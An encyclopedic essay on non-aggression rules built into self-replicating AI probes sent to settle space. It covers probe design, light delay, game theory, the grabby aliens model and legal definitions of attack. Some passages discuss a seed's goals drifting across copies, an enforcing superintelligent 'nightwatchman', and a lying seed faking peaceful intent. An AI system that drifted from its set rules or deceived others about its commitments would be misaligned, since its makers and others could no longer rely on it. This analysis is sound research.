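# Non-Aggression Commitments in Self-Replicating AI Sent to Settle Space

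## What is proposed, and the background to it

A non-aggression commitment is a rule that engineers would build into a self-replicating, AI-run spacecraft, forbidding it and all its copies from ever attacking first. Such a spacecraft, called a seed, travels to another star, builds a colony from the rock and sunlight there, and sends out more seeds. The rule covers anyone the seeds and colonies may meet, including alien civilizations and colonies founded by other seeds from Earth.

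Suppose a seed leaves Earth with this rule and its descendants spread outward at half the speed of light. Five thousand years later one of their colonies, at most 2,500 light years from Earth, notices the waste heat of machinery around a neighbouring star, and then around several more. It has found another expander, a civilization (biological or artificial) that keeps settling new stars. The colony cannot tell what the other civilization wants. If it asks Earth, the reply will take up to 5,000 years to arrive, and the other civilization will keep growing in the meantime. The colony could attack now, while the other civilization holds only a few stars, but the rule forbids it.

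### Self-replicating probes

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that a machine could, in principle, build a copy of itself. His design, the universal constructor, can make any device if it has the materials and a program describing the device. To reproduce, it follows the instructions in its own program to build a new machine, then copies those instructions into the new machine without executing them. A rule against attacking would be part of the instructions, so each new machine would inherit it.

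The physicist Frank Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, proposed sending this machine to other stars. A civilization would have to pay for only a few probes, enough for one to copy itself in another solar system, and the copies would spread through the galaxy at no further cost. Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, quotes Tipler's estimate that this would take 300 million years, which is short compared with the galaxy's age of some ten billion. Since nobody has seen such probes, Tipler concluded that no other intelligent beings exist. The astronomers William Newman and Carl Sagan replied that wise civilizations would never build self-replicating machines, because the machines would threaten everyone, including their makers.

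Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, extended the argument from one galaxy to many. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does and to automate any task, and asked what known physics would then permit. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram and grow into trees that produce more acorns, so a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI, seemed reasonable to them. Their upper limit was 500 tons, the mass of a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. For energy, they proposed that machines mine Mercury and turn it into mirrors around the Sun. The mirrors would power more mining, and the planet would be used up in about 31 years. Fixed launchers would then fire the probes straight at other galaxies, and the probes would carry fuel only for braking.

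| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Probes launched | Launch time, using all the captured sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 1.52 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 2 hours 19 minutes |

The six hours in the title is the time needed to launch those 1.52 billion probes in the fusion case. The launch takes 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the mirrors deliver a third of it, and the launchers waste half of that. About 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts reach the probes, so the launch takes roughly 21,600 seconds, or six hours. With 500-ton replicators, the same job would take 11,400 years.

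Armstrong and Sandberg admit that dust is a weak point of the design. They say that getting beyond our local group would become problematic if large grains were ten times as common between galaxies as they assumed. Dust is thicker inside the Milky Way, but in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), an interview for the AI safety institute MIRI, Sandberg still thought settling our own galaxy would be straightforward, though he said that demonstrating it would need much more engineering study.

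For a built-in rule, the number of generations matters more than the number of probes, because a seed's goals can drift, or gradually change, with each round of copying. Probes need not hop from star to star, since a longer trip requires little more than extra time. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about two rounds of replication could reach every star that Earth's seeds can ever reach. They also say that a single decision-maker could set the probes' programming and that it could then "remain unchangeable", but they do not show how a designer would achieve that.

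### Light delay

A signal takes one year to cross each light year. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), the philosopher Phil Torres gives the example of Gliese 581 d, a planet 20.4 light years away. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to get there, and its message of safe arrival would take another 20 to come back, so the people who launched it would wait about a century to learn that it had landed. For the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, a question and its answer would take five million years. The expansion of the universe is also accelerating, and in the far future distant regions will move apart too fast for any signal to cross between them.

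No home government could supervise a seed under these conditions. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat who writes on contact with extraterrestrials, noted in 2013 that new instructions take years to reach a single probe, and the senders wait more years to find out whether it obeyed. Punishment would not work well either, because if an aggressor conquers an inhabited galaxy, the neighbouring galaxies may not hear of it for millions of years.

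Whatever restrains a seed has to travel on board. Engineers could still send updates after launch. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) describes work on AI probes by Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter, who suggested transmitting improved AI to a probe at light speed. But an update would take a year to arrive for every light year it travels, and someone could use the channel that lets Earth amend the rule to delete it.

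### Why anyone would want such a rule

Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018, and more briefly in the *Nautilus* article, that colonizing space would make war and suffering more likely. As settlers spread, natural selection and technology would turn them into different species with different cultures, until they could no longer tell what the others intended. Distrust would then start a security dilemma, in which each side arms to be safe and sees the other's arms as preparations to attack. Torres stressed that this can happen even when everyone's intentions are peaceful.

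On Earth, the standard remedy for conflict is what the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called a "Leviathan", a government strong enough to keep the peace among its subjects. Light delay rules out such a government between stars. Torres thought deterrence would fail too, because a victim with a great many civilizations in range could not be sure who had struck, and because defences have often lagged behind new weapons. A colony that merely fears an attack then has a reason to strike first. Torres concluded that humanity should delay colonization for as long as it can. Brian Tomasik raised a related worry in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, where he argued that colonization would probably multiply suffering even with humans in control.

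The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, rejected nearly all of this. He argued that aggression and territoriality are products of natural selection, and that beings who have left biological evolution behind should be expected to lose them. He also thought interstellar war was nearly a contradiction in terms. The attacker faces enormous delays and supply problems, while the defender is orders of magnitude better at reconnaissance and massing forces and, if desperate, can destroy whatever the attacker came for. Billions of undefended stars would be easier targets. On galaxy-destroying weapons, he calculated that unbinding the stars of the Milky Way would take the total mass-energy of more than 3,000 Suns. He also argued that distance does less harm than Torres supposed, because delays of years or decades resemble those of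 ancient empires, and only delays of millennia or more have the effects Torres described.

Ćirković also objected that Torres's argument assumes there are no aliens able to colonize. If there are, and Torres is right about how colonizers behave, then staying home makes humanity an easy target.

In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the law scholar John Danaher concluded that Torres's premises show only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. He suspected that isolation would make conflict less likely, since colonies 200 light years apart with no shared resources have little to fight over.

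Ćirković's argument about logistics is stronger than his argument about motives. A security dilemma can arise without inherited aggression, between any two parties, including machines, that value their survival and cannot be sure of each other's intentions. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a first strike across interstellar distances could work. Fear gives neither side a reason to attack if such a strike could not succeed. If it could, a rule against attacking first would target the mechanism Torres described and offer a middle course between staying home and settling space ready to strike.

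### Where the proposal comes from

A search found no founding document for this proposal, which combines parts of several literatures. Michaud asked in 2013 what a probe's "rules of engagement" should be if it met intelligent life, and whether its makers could give it a conscience. He advised never letting such machines reproduce. A 2018 interview with Sandberg, published by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, raises the idea of settling some things for all our descendants before they disperse too far to coordinate. *Far coordination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed freezing a constitution before the colonies separate. AI systems could enforce it, or the colonists could modify themselves so that they could not break it. The post identifies stasis as the drawback, because a people that cannot amend its constitution may cope badly with surprises.

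The nearest thing to a full proposal is Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which builds on a passing suggestion in a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, which would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony that the probe founds. It would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. It would enforce a narrow code of rules that protects property rights and forbids acts that could destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. The writers concede that a bad code might become permanent and that one bug shared by every nightwatchman would endanger every colony. They say they would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only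 the narrow code.

Forethought designed the nightwatchman to keep order among colonies that share an origin, and mentions aliens only as a threat the colonies might pay to defend against. A non-aggression commitment applies the same machinery to how the colonies treat aliens, who had no part in writing the code and cannot inspect it.

### Two games and a broken promise

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of the meeting between the colony and the other expander. Each side either holds its fire or strikes. Because of light delay, each must choose before it can learn the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, and only their ranking matters to the structure of the game. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

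In the prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each do better by informing on the other, striking pays whatever the other side does:

| | B holds | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A strikes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by striking and 3 by holding. If B strikes, A gets 1 by striking and 0 by holding. B reasons the same way, so both strike and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held.

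The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag together, while each could catch a hare alone. Here peace is worth more than a successful attack, perhaps because war ruins what the winner would gain:

| | B holds | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A wants to hold if B holds, and to strike if B strikes. If A thinks B will hold with probability *p*, holding has an average payoff of 4*p* and striking has an average payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Two peaceful civilizations can therefore destroy each other in this game because each is only 60 per cent sure that the other will hold.

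A built-in rule has opposite effects in the two games. In the stag hunt, if A binds itself to hold and B believes it, B's best reply is to hold as well, so one side's commitment secures peace for both. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same commitment lets B strike and collect a payoff of 4. A rule never to attack *first* lets A hit back, but this helps only if enough of A would survive to do so. Otherwise, A needs B to be bound too. According to the dark forest argument, a civilization that detects another should hide from it or destroy it because it cannot know the other's intentions. This argument assumes that the real situation is close to the first table.

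Both tables describe a single moment. Over centuries, colonies also face the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and nobody could stop it. Suppose an old colony and a young one share a region worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of that. Today the old colony would have a three-in-four chance of winning, so war is worth 60 to it (three quarters of the remaining 80) and 20 to the young one. Both would do better with a permanent split of 70 to 30. But the young colony is growing, and in a thousand years the odds will be reversed. War will then be worth 60 to the young colony, so it will accept no less, leaving at most 40 for the old one. Because the old colony can foresee this, it does better to attack now and take its 60, unless the years in between are worth a great deal to it. This is true even if the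 young colony sincerely promises to keep to the original split. If the young colony could make itself unable to break that promise, the old one would no longer have this reason to attack. A non-aggression commitment is an attempt to build that inability into a machine.

### Four properties of a pledge

A pledge of this kind can have four properties that are easy to confuse. One is that it is rational to make, meaning that the maker can expect to do better with it than without it. This is true of a believed pledge in the stag hunt, but not of a one-sided pledge in the prisoner's dilemma that leaves the maker unable to retaliate, however sincere it is.

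A non-aggression commitment is binding if its maker cannot break it even when doing so would benefit them. A government may rationally pledge that its self-replicating AI will never attack first, but the pledge is not binding if the government keeps a command that switches the rule off.

A pledge is lasting if it still holds after thousands of years and many rounds of copying. Even if the first seed cannot override its non-aggression rule, a colony several generations later may have redesigned its factories or come to interpret "attack" more narrowly than the first engineers did.

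Finally, the pledge may or may not be credible, meaning that a rival has good reason to expect the seed to keep it. A rival might doubt a pledge that the seed will keep, or believe one that it will break. From a distance, a seed with a perfect, permanent rule looks much like a seed without one. Forethought makes a similar point about trade between galaxies, observing that computers running one kind of mind would look from space about the same as computers running another. A lying seed would also send the same peaceful message as an honest one, and could do so just as easily. If the rival knows this, the message alone gives it little reason to refrain from attacking.

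## When expanding civilizations would meet

A rule against attacking first has no effect until somebody is close enough to attack. Neighbouring colonies from Earth would be that close after roughly 75 to 750 years of travel. In the best-known estimate, the first meeting with aliens comes between 200 million and 2 billion years from now, though later work on the same model leaves a good chance that it never happens.

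### The grabby aliens model

The estimate comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, a 2021 paper by the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands in all directions at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it takes, and never loses that space except to another grabby civilization. Once it holds a region, no other civilization can evolve there under a sky with no visible aliens, as humans did. The model has three parameters: the number of hard steps on the way to advanced life, the rate at which grabby civilizations appear, and the speed at which they spread.

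A hard step is an evolutionary transition so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one step grows in proportion to the time available, and the chances multiply, so the chance of completing *n* steps within a time *T* grows as *T*ⁿ. On the few planets that succeed, the steps divide the available time, on average, into *n* + 1 equal parts, even if some steps are much harder than others. Earth's habitable window is about 5.4 billion years. Treating the 1.1 billion or so years that remain as one of these parts suggests 5.4/1.1 − 1, or about 4 steps. Using the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear suggests 12 or 13. Hanson and colleagues used 6 as a cautious middle value and considered 3 to 12 plausible.

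With that many steps, humanity looks early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand. If there are six hard steps, a planet habitable for 50 billion years is a million times more likely to produce advanced life than one habitable for 5 billion. Most advanced life should therefore appear long after us. Hanson and colleagues calculate that humans are among the first 1 per cent of civilizations if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years. Even if no planet lasts beyond 10 billion years, six steps put us in the first 11 per cent. They explain our early appearance by proposing that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe. If so, any civilization that evolves in unoccupied space must do so before the expanders arrive, which makes a date like ours typical.

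The same date fixes the rate at which expanders appear. Suppose they will close our region to newcomers at time *T* after the Big Bang. With six steps, half of the civilizations that arise before *T* do so after 0.89*T*, because 0.89⁶ is about one half. If humanity is a typical arrival, 13.8 billion years is 0.89*T*, so *T* is 1.7 billion years from now. With twelve steps, civilizations tend to arise closer to *T*, which is then only 0.8 billion years from now. Hanson and colleagues make a fuller calculation by simulating many civilizations scattered through space and giving humanity an equal probability of holding any rank among them. They count our date as a possible starting date for an expander whether or not humans ever expand.

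They infer how fast civilizations expand from the fact that we see none in the sky. In their simulations, expanders already hold a third to a half of the universe by the time a new one typically appears. If expanders were slow, we would see them filling patches of sky much larger than the full Moon. Fast expanders arrive soon after their light does, so they already occupy almost every place from which they could be seen. Speeds below a third of the speed of light fit the evidence badly, and they conclude that expanders travel at more than half the speed of light.

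They give detailed results for two scenarios. The table shows how long after its origin a civilization's descendants first meet another expander.

| Share of civilizations that have met another | 6 steps, half of light speed | 12 steps, three quarters of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% | 488 million years | 188 million years |
| 75% | 2.2 billion years | 882 million years |

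In the slower scenario, more than three quarters of expanders can already see another one when they start expanding. We see none, so the faster scenario fits our observations better. In that scenario, at least a quarter of expanders wait 425 million years or more before they see another.

The overall estimates are that expanders now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density used in these estimates, such a territory would fill a cube between 370 million and 2.5 billion light years on a side. In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2018), the physicist S. Jay Olson reached similar distances without assuming hard steps. Olson ran 81 scenarios with different speeds and histories of planet formation. In nearly all of them, astronomers would have to look at least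 250 million light years out to expect to see one expander. But Olson also used humanity's arrival date to set the rate at which expanders appear, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Seeds might come across quiet civilizations, which never expand, before they meet another expander. If there are a thousand quiet civilizations for every expander, a territory of a million galaxies would contain about a thousand quiet ones, and most might be long dead. Hanson and colleagues find that the ratio of quiet civilizations to expanders would have to exceed ten thousand for us to expect even one quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. It would have to exceed ten million for us to expect one to be active there now, assuming that such civilizations last a million years.

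### Where the border would fall

The model does not specify whether expanders fight when they meet or settle on a peaceful border. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) works out the peaceful case, assuming that both sides expand at the same speed and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. Two expanders that honoured a non-aggression commitment would divide galaxies in roughly this way if they also agreed on who may claim unsettled ones.

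The border consists of the points that both frontiers reach at the same moment. If the two civilizations started together, it is a plane halfway between them. If one had a head start, every point on the border is further from the early starter's home than from the late starter's, by the distance the early starter had covered when the other set out. Those points form a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the late starter.

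In an example that ignores the expansion of the universe, two civilizations a billion light years apart both expand at half the speed of light. One starts 400 million years earlier, so it has spread 200 million light years when the other sets out. The frontiers close the remaining 800 million light years at a combined rate of one light year per year and meet 800 million years later. Along the line between them, the early starter then holds 600 million light years and the late starter 400 million.

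The late starter's leading colonies first see the early starter halfway through this period, 400 million years before the meeting. The light they receive is 800 million years old and shows a civilization just setting out, but by then its territory has a radius of 400 million light years. When the early starter first sees the late starter, the late starter's territory already has a radius of 267 million light years, so neither side can catch the other while it is small. Faster expansion also shortens the warning. At nine tenths of light speed, the same two civilizations meet after about 356 million years, and the late starter first sees its rival only 40 million years before they meet.

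The expansion of the universe delays meetings and can prevent them. Suppose that, as the late starter launches, it sees a rival 3 billion light years away also just setting out. By Olson's formulas, the two never meet if they travel at less than about 8 per cent of light speed. At 30 per cent they do meet, and the late starter keeps about 55 per cent of the volume it would have had alone. It keeps 35 per cent at half the speed of light and only 6 per cent at nine tenths. In absolute terms, its territory is largest at around three quarters of light speed. At higher speeds, it loses more territory to the rival's head start than it gains from its own greater reach.

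Olson calls a civilization trapped if it runs into a border in every direction before cosmic expansion would have stopped it. Two visible rivals are enough to trap a civilization that starts later. If both are 3 billion light years away and at right angles in the sky, it is trapped at expansion speeds above 76 per cent of light speed. If they are in opposite directions, the threshold is about 29 per cent. A trapped civilization that keeps its non-aggression commitment can never grow again without its neighbours' consent, so the commitment would restrict trapped civilizations most.

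### Doubts about the dates

*Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes a video in which the astronomer David Kipping criticized the grabby aliens model. Kipping objected that nobody knows whether evolution works through hard steps. He also thought an easier explanation for our early date was that the small red stars that live longest cannot host creatures like us. He complained that no experiment could refute a theory of aliens who travel at nearly the speed of light.

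Hanson and colleagues had already addressed the point about red stars, arguing that flares and similar hazards rule out only life that follows a path close to Earth's, and that ocean worlds would escape most of these hazards. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) describes the hypothesis as verifiable in principle by searching distant galaxies for signs of engineering. That helps only if the civilizations expand slowly enough for their light to reach us well before they do.

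*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses a model without hard steps, in which every galaxy has the same small chance λ per billion years of launching something that spreads by itself. The share of the universe taken by now is 1 − e^(−*k*λ), where *k* depends on the speed of spread and on when launches could begin. With launches possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of light speed, half the universe is taken by now if one galaxy in a million has ever launched anything. Near light speed, one in a billion is enough. A universe can therefore be crowded without hard steps, although Hanson's particular dates depend on them.

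A deeper problem is how to reason from the fact that we exist. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to hypotheses that imply more observers like us. The self-sampling assumption gives more weight to hypotheses under which we would be more typical of the observers who exist. In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Tristan Cook rebuilt the model and applied each assumption to three sets of starting assumptions, ranging from optimistic to pessimistic about how common life is. Under self-indication, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe was below 0.1 per cent in all three. Under self-sampling, it was 64, 85 and 92 per cent.

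Hanson's argument implicitly uses self-sampling, so this was a failure to replicate his result. Cook traced the failure to the earliness puzzle. Humans look early only if there are many hard steps and planets can stay habitable for a very long time. But if both are true, creatures on a short-lived planet like ours are rare, even with a deadline. Self-sampling therefore counts against that combination, and without the combination there is no puzzle for the existence of expanders to explain. Hanson disputed this in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (2022). Cook then granted that the difficulty of particular evolutionary steps gives separate grounds for expecting more than three hard steps, but otherwise stood by the criticism. If planets around long-lived stars turned out to be suitable for advanced life, self-sampling too would favour expanders in our future.

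Whom to count is also disputed. Lorec, in *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, objected that a deadline cannot explain why any individual finds themselves early if the expanders' own territories will be full of sentient beings. When Cook counted those beings too, the self-sampling figures rose only slightly, to 68, 89 and 95 per cent. This fits a more general result by Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. Within their framework, the choice of whom to count does not affect the substantive conclusions as long as the group is large enough. The choice between self-indication and self-sampling matters far more, and philosophers have not settled it.

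Even if other expanding civilizations exist, the expected wait until we could see one varies widely between scenarios. Cook estimates that in the scenario that best fits our observations, about 7,000 arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, and the median time until one becomes visible from Earth is 1.5 billion years. In another scenario, which he thinks people who want to maximize total welfare should act on, about 150 arise and the median wait is 20 billion years.

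All these estimates assume that we would notice an expander. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects AI-run expansion to be hard to see because its light probes would hibernate for long periods and copy themselves only within limits. He argues that a civilization has reason to send such probes whenever *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe at home, *V* the value it places on surviving, and *c* the cost of the programme. The cost is small, since a 10-kilogram probe at 1 per cent of light speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. If expanders behave like this, we can infer little from an empty sky about how fast they travel or how near they are. Hanson and colleagues accept part of this, saying that if expanders alter their territory only subtly, present data cannot determine how fast they expand, and astronomers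 should look for faint circular borders.

Ivliev's own figures weaken the objection. He estimates that a single civilization could fill its part of the galaxy with quiet probes in about ten million years, so an old civilization nearby should have left some in the solar system. Nobody has found any, and he concludes that probably no such civilization arose within reach. But the search for such probes has hardly begun. If he is wrong, a seed could find alien machines at one of the first stars it visits.

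### Who tests the rule, and when

Ivliev counts about 10,000 target systems within 100 light years of the Sun, an average spacing of about 7.5 light years. This table gives the times for colonies from Earth, based on that spacing and his travel speeds of 1 and 10 per cent of light speed.

| Other party | Time until a meeting |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring colony from Earth | 75 to 750 years of travel |
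| Colony from Earth across the galaxy | 1 to 10 million years of travel |
| Alien expander, by Hanson's estimate | 200 million to 2 billion years |
| Alien expander, if self-sampling is right | Probably never |

Early encounters between colonies sent from Earth would test whether they follow the non-aggression rule. These colonies would meet after few rounds of copying, so the rule would have had little time to drift. Each would know what the other's designers wrote, which would make the other's pledge easier to believe, though not certain. They could still come into conflict, and these encounters would show whether a colony holds back when it would gain from attacking, and whether two colonies define "attack" the same way.

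Meeting a quiet alien civilization, one confined to a single planet, would also test a self-replicating AI's commitment to non-aggression. The AI would not need to trust the aliens, because they could do little to harm it.

Meeting another expanding civilization would test whether the non-aggression rule had lasted and whether outsiders could believe it. Hanson's shortest headline estimate of the time until such a meeting is 200 million years, about 40,000 times as long as recorded history. The colony that makes contact might also be many rounds of replication removed from Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches need only about two rounds, but Hanson and colleagues picture a frontier that stops, builds up local industry and moves on. They expect competition to favour whatever behaviour keeps it moving. The colonies that reached the border first would then descend from those that had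 expanded fastest, and the aliens would have to judge those colonies' version of the rule.

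## What counts as an attack

A rule against attacking first is only as clear as its definition of an attack. The definition limits what a colony may do to others and, because the rule permits hitting back, also determines what others can do before the colony may use force against them. A broad definition therefore restrains a colony more but also gives it more excuses for war.

### Force, capacity or harm

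The narrowest definition of an attack is the use of force across a border. In international law, the UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) takes a version of this view, defining aggression as one state's use of armed force against another's sovereignty, territory or independence. Its examples include invasion, bombardment, blockade of ports, attacks on another state's fleets and the sending of armed bands. First use of force counts as evidence of aggression, but the Security Council may decide otherwise, for instance if the act was too minor. The Council may also decide that acts not listed are aggression.

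The Soviet Union proposed a definition of aggression in 1950, and diplomats needed four special committees and 24 years to agree on one, according to Wilmshurst's *Definition of Aggression* (2008). An expert who studied the question for the UN's law commission thought aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition". Others feared that any list of aggressive acts would be incomplete and therefore misleading. The final text leaves out threats, and the Security Council has almost never used it.

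An attack could instead be defined by its result, as anything that takes away another party's capacity to act and decide for itself. This definition covers sabotage and hostile software as well as bombs, and it works where nobody has drawn a border. But it permits small acts of aggression. A civilization that loses one star out of a thousand can still act and decide, so an aggressor could take its stars one at a time.

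The broadest candidate definition of an attack is any harm to another's interests. It comes from metalaw, a proposed body of law for dealings between intelligent species. In 1956 the space lawyer Andrew Haley rewrote the Golden Rule as "Do unto others as they would have you do unto them." In 1970 the Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan proposed eleven rules, which Freitas (1979) lists in order of precedence in *Xenology*. The fifth forbids any act that harms another race. Others give every race the right to its own living space and to self-defense.

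Read literally, a ban on harm forbids most competition, since every star a colony takes is one that nobody else can have. Applying the ban also requires knowing what aliens want. Centauri Dreams' *Toward a New ‘Prime Directive’* (2012) quotes Freitas's objection that nobody can find this out without interacting with them, which may itself do damage. Freitas also described a measure that does not depend on anyone's wishes, under which an act is harmful if it increases another race's entropy, or disorder. This measure could miss harms such as sealing a civilization inside its home system, which need not make it more disordered.

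Metalaw could also permit the violence it was meant to prevent. In the critique *Metalaw*, Bohlander, a judge and professor of international criminal law, argues that the rules on harm, self-defence and protecting one's own species might together justify exterminating another. Fasan's second rule is even worse for a non-aggression commitment because it releases a race from any rule when obeying would amount to suicide. A colony convinced that it must strike first or die would be free to strike, even though the commitment exists for that situation.

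The table applies the three definitions to some hard cases.

| Act | Force across a border | Loss of capacity to act | Any harm to interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling an empty star that another expander has said it will claim | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Burning shared resources in a race | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Surrounding a slower civilization | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden |
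| Taking a system that holds only microbes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if only intelligent beings count |
| Sending a persuasive message | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if it leaves the receiver worse off |
| Sending a message that takes over the receiver's machines | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Dismantling probes found in one's own territory | Probably allowed | Forbidden if the probe has a mind | Forbidden |
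| Threatening without acting | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Striking a berserker that has not yet fired | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### Where the definitions go wrong

Olson showed that two expanding neighbours can trap a late starter without firing a shot. The closest act on the UN list is blockade. Landlocked states wanted blockade to include cutting off their access to the sea, but they got only a note saying that the definition does not justify closing their routes. Encirclement takes away a civilization's capacity to act only if that capacity includes growth. But if growth is included, a colony counts as attacking everyone it outpaces, and if it is left out, a colony may lawfully confine a civilization to a single star system. A right of passage would be a compromise, but the surrounding colonies would have to let fast alien craft fly through their space.

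Messages are easier to classify. Bohlander notes that a signal could carry a virus designed to weaken Earth's defences, or could itself be a hostile AI. Both can take away the receiver's capacity to decide without armed force, while an ordinary argument leaves that capacity intact. The distinction is less clear when the sender is much better at persuading than the receiver is at resisting. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) proposes that anyone you allow to influence your beliefs should give you true and helpful ones. Critch thinks distant civilizations might independently develop norms like this that protect boundaries, including one that visitors get consent first. A reviewer of the post found the idea plausible but far from clear, since Critch had offered little mathematics to support it. A seed would also have to find somebody before it could ask for consent.

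None of the three definitions distinguishes threats to attack first from threats to retaliate. An expander that says "leave this star or we will destroy you" may get the star without using force. But a peaceful colony also relies on threatening to hit back if attacked. A workable rule would ban the first kind of threat and permit the second.

Probes raise the question of who is trespassing. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state keeps ownership of its spacecraft wherever they land, but this does not give it a right to leave them there. In the UN negotiations, coastal states feared that acting against foreign ships to protect fish stocks would count as aggression, and a note preserved their authority within their own jurisdiction. A colony could claim the same authority over its own system. But an alien seed may have a mind, in which case dismantling it would be killing. And if alien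 probes hibernate for long periods, as Ivliev expects, the supposed intruder may have arrived before the colony did.

All three definitions forbid striking a berserker, a self-replicating machine that hunts civilizations, before it fires. One older proposal in Freitas's collection, by the jurist Modesto Seara Vázquez, would permit self-defence against aliens who refuse peaceful cooperation and become an imminent threat. The defenders could do only what was needed to remove the danger, and could not try to exterminate the aliens. This helps with a real berserker, but it depends on how the defenders interpret "imminent", and a frightened colony could call any unfamiliar machine a berserker.

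Microbes fall outside Fasan's rules, which cover only beings with intelligence and free will. Michaud observes that people already take care not to contaminate other planets, and suggests that a probe should not land on a world suspected of having life. Concern about contamination is a good reason for a separate conservation rule but a poor one for widening the definition of an attack, because microbes cannot fear an attack or respond to one. The greater danger is that settlers might invade an intelligent society's home because they believed the system held only microbes. Michaud doubts that a probe would recognize very unfamiliar life, or an intelligent society that sent no radio signals and did not pollute its air.

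### Arriving without seeming to attack

*MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013), a paper on whether fear of retaliation would deter interstellar attacks, calculates the kinetic energy of a 1,000-kilogram craft. The last column compares this energy with the paper's figure for all the nuclear weapons on Earth, 6.5 gigatons of TNT.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy (gigatons of TNT) | Share of Earth's nuclear weapons |
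|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.107 | 2% |
| 25% | 0.709 | 11% |
| 50% | 3.33 | 51% |
| 75% | 11 | 170% |
| 99% | 130.8 | 2,000% |

At a large fraction of light speed, an explorer and a missile differ only in where they are going and whether they slow down. Even the 30-gram replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg proposed would hit with the energy of about 100 kilotons of TNT at half the speed of light. Korhonen estimates that a telescope as good as Hubble might detect a large probe approaching at 12 per cent of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before impact. He imagines a human probe flying through a system that seems empty and accidentally damaging a hidden civilization, which strikes back to prevent further "attacks".

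A seed has to brake before it can settle, and it can make its arrival less alarming by braking early. At 1 per cent of light speed, a 1,000-kilogram craft has kinetic energy equivalent to about one megaton of TNT, some 3,000 times less than at half light speed. If it slowed to that speed a tenth of a light year out, the rest of the trip would take ten years, a short time compared with a journey of centuries. However, early braking would reassure the inhabitants only if they noticed it, and the rocket's exhaust would point roughly towards them while the craft slowed. They would also have no guarantee that the craft was harmless once it stopped.

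### The race for empty stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who land at a star, build up industry and launch more seeds, with each star going to whoever lands first. Suppose settlers at the front launch enough seeds to found two new colonies on average. They could leave sooner or fly faster, lose more seeds on the way and still found one. Settlers who did this would pull ahead, so in the long run the front would belong to those who had given up all growth for speed, and only one seed from each star would survive to found another colony.

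These settlers would also put a lot of resources into tougher seeds. If the risk per light year is constant, doubling how far seeds can penetrate changes their chance of surviving a trip to its square root. If one plain seed in a trillion survives, one in a million would survive after one doubling and one in a thousand after two. A star's resources could therefore go mostly into seeds that never arrive.

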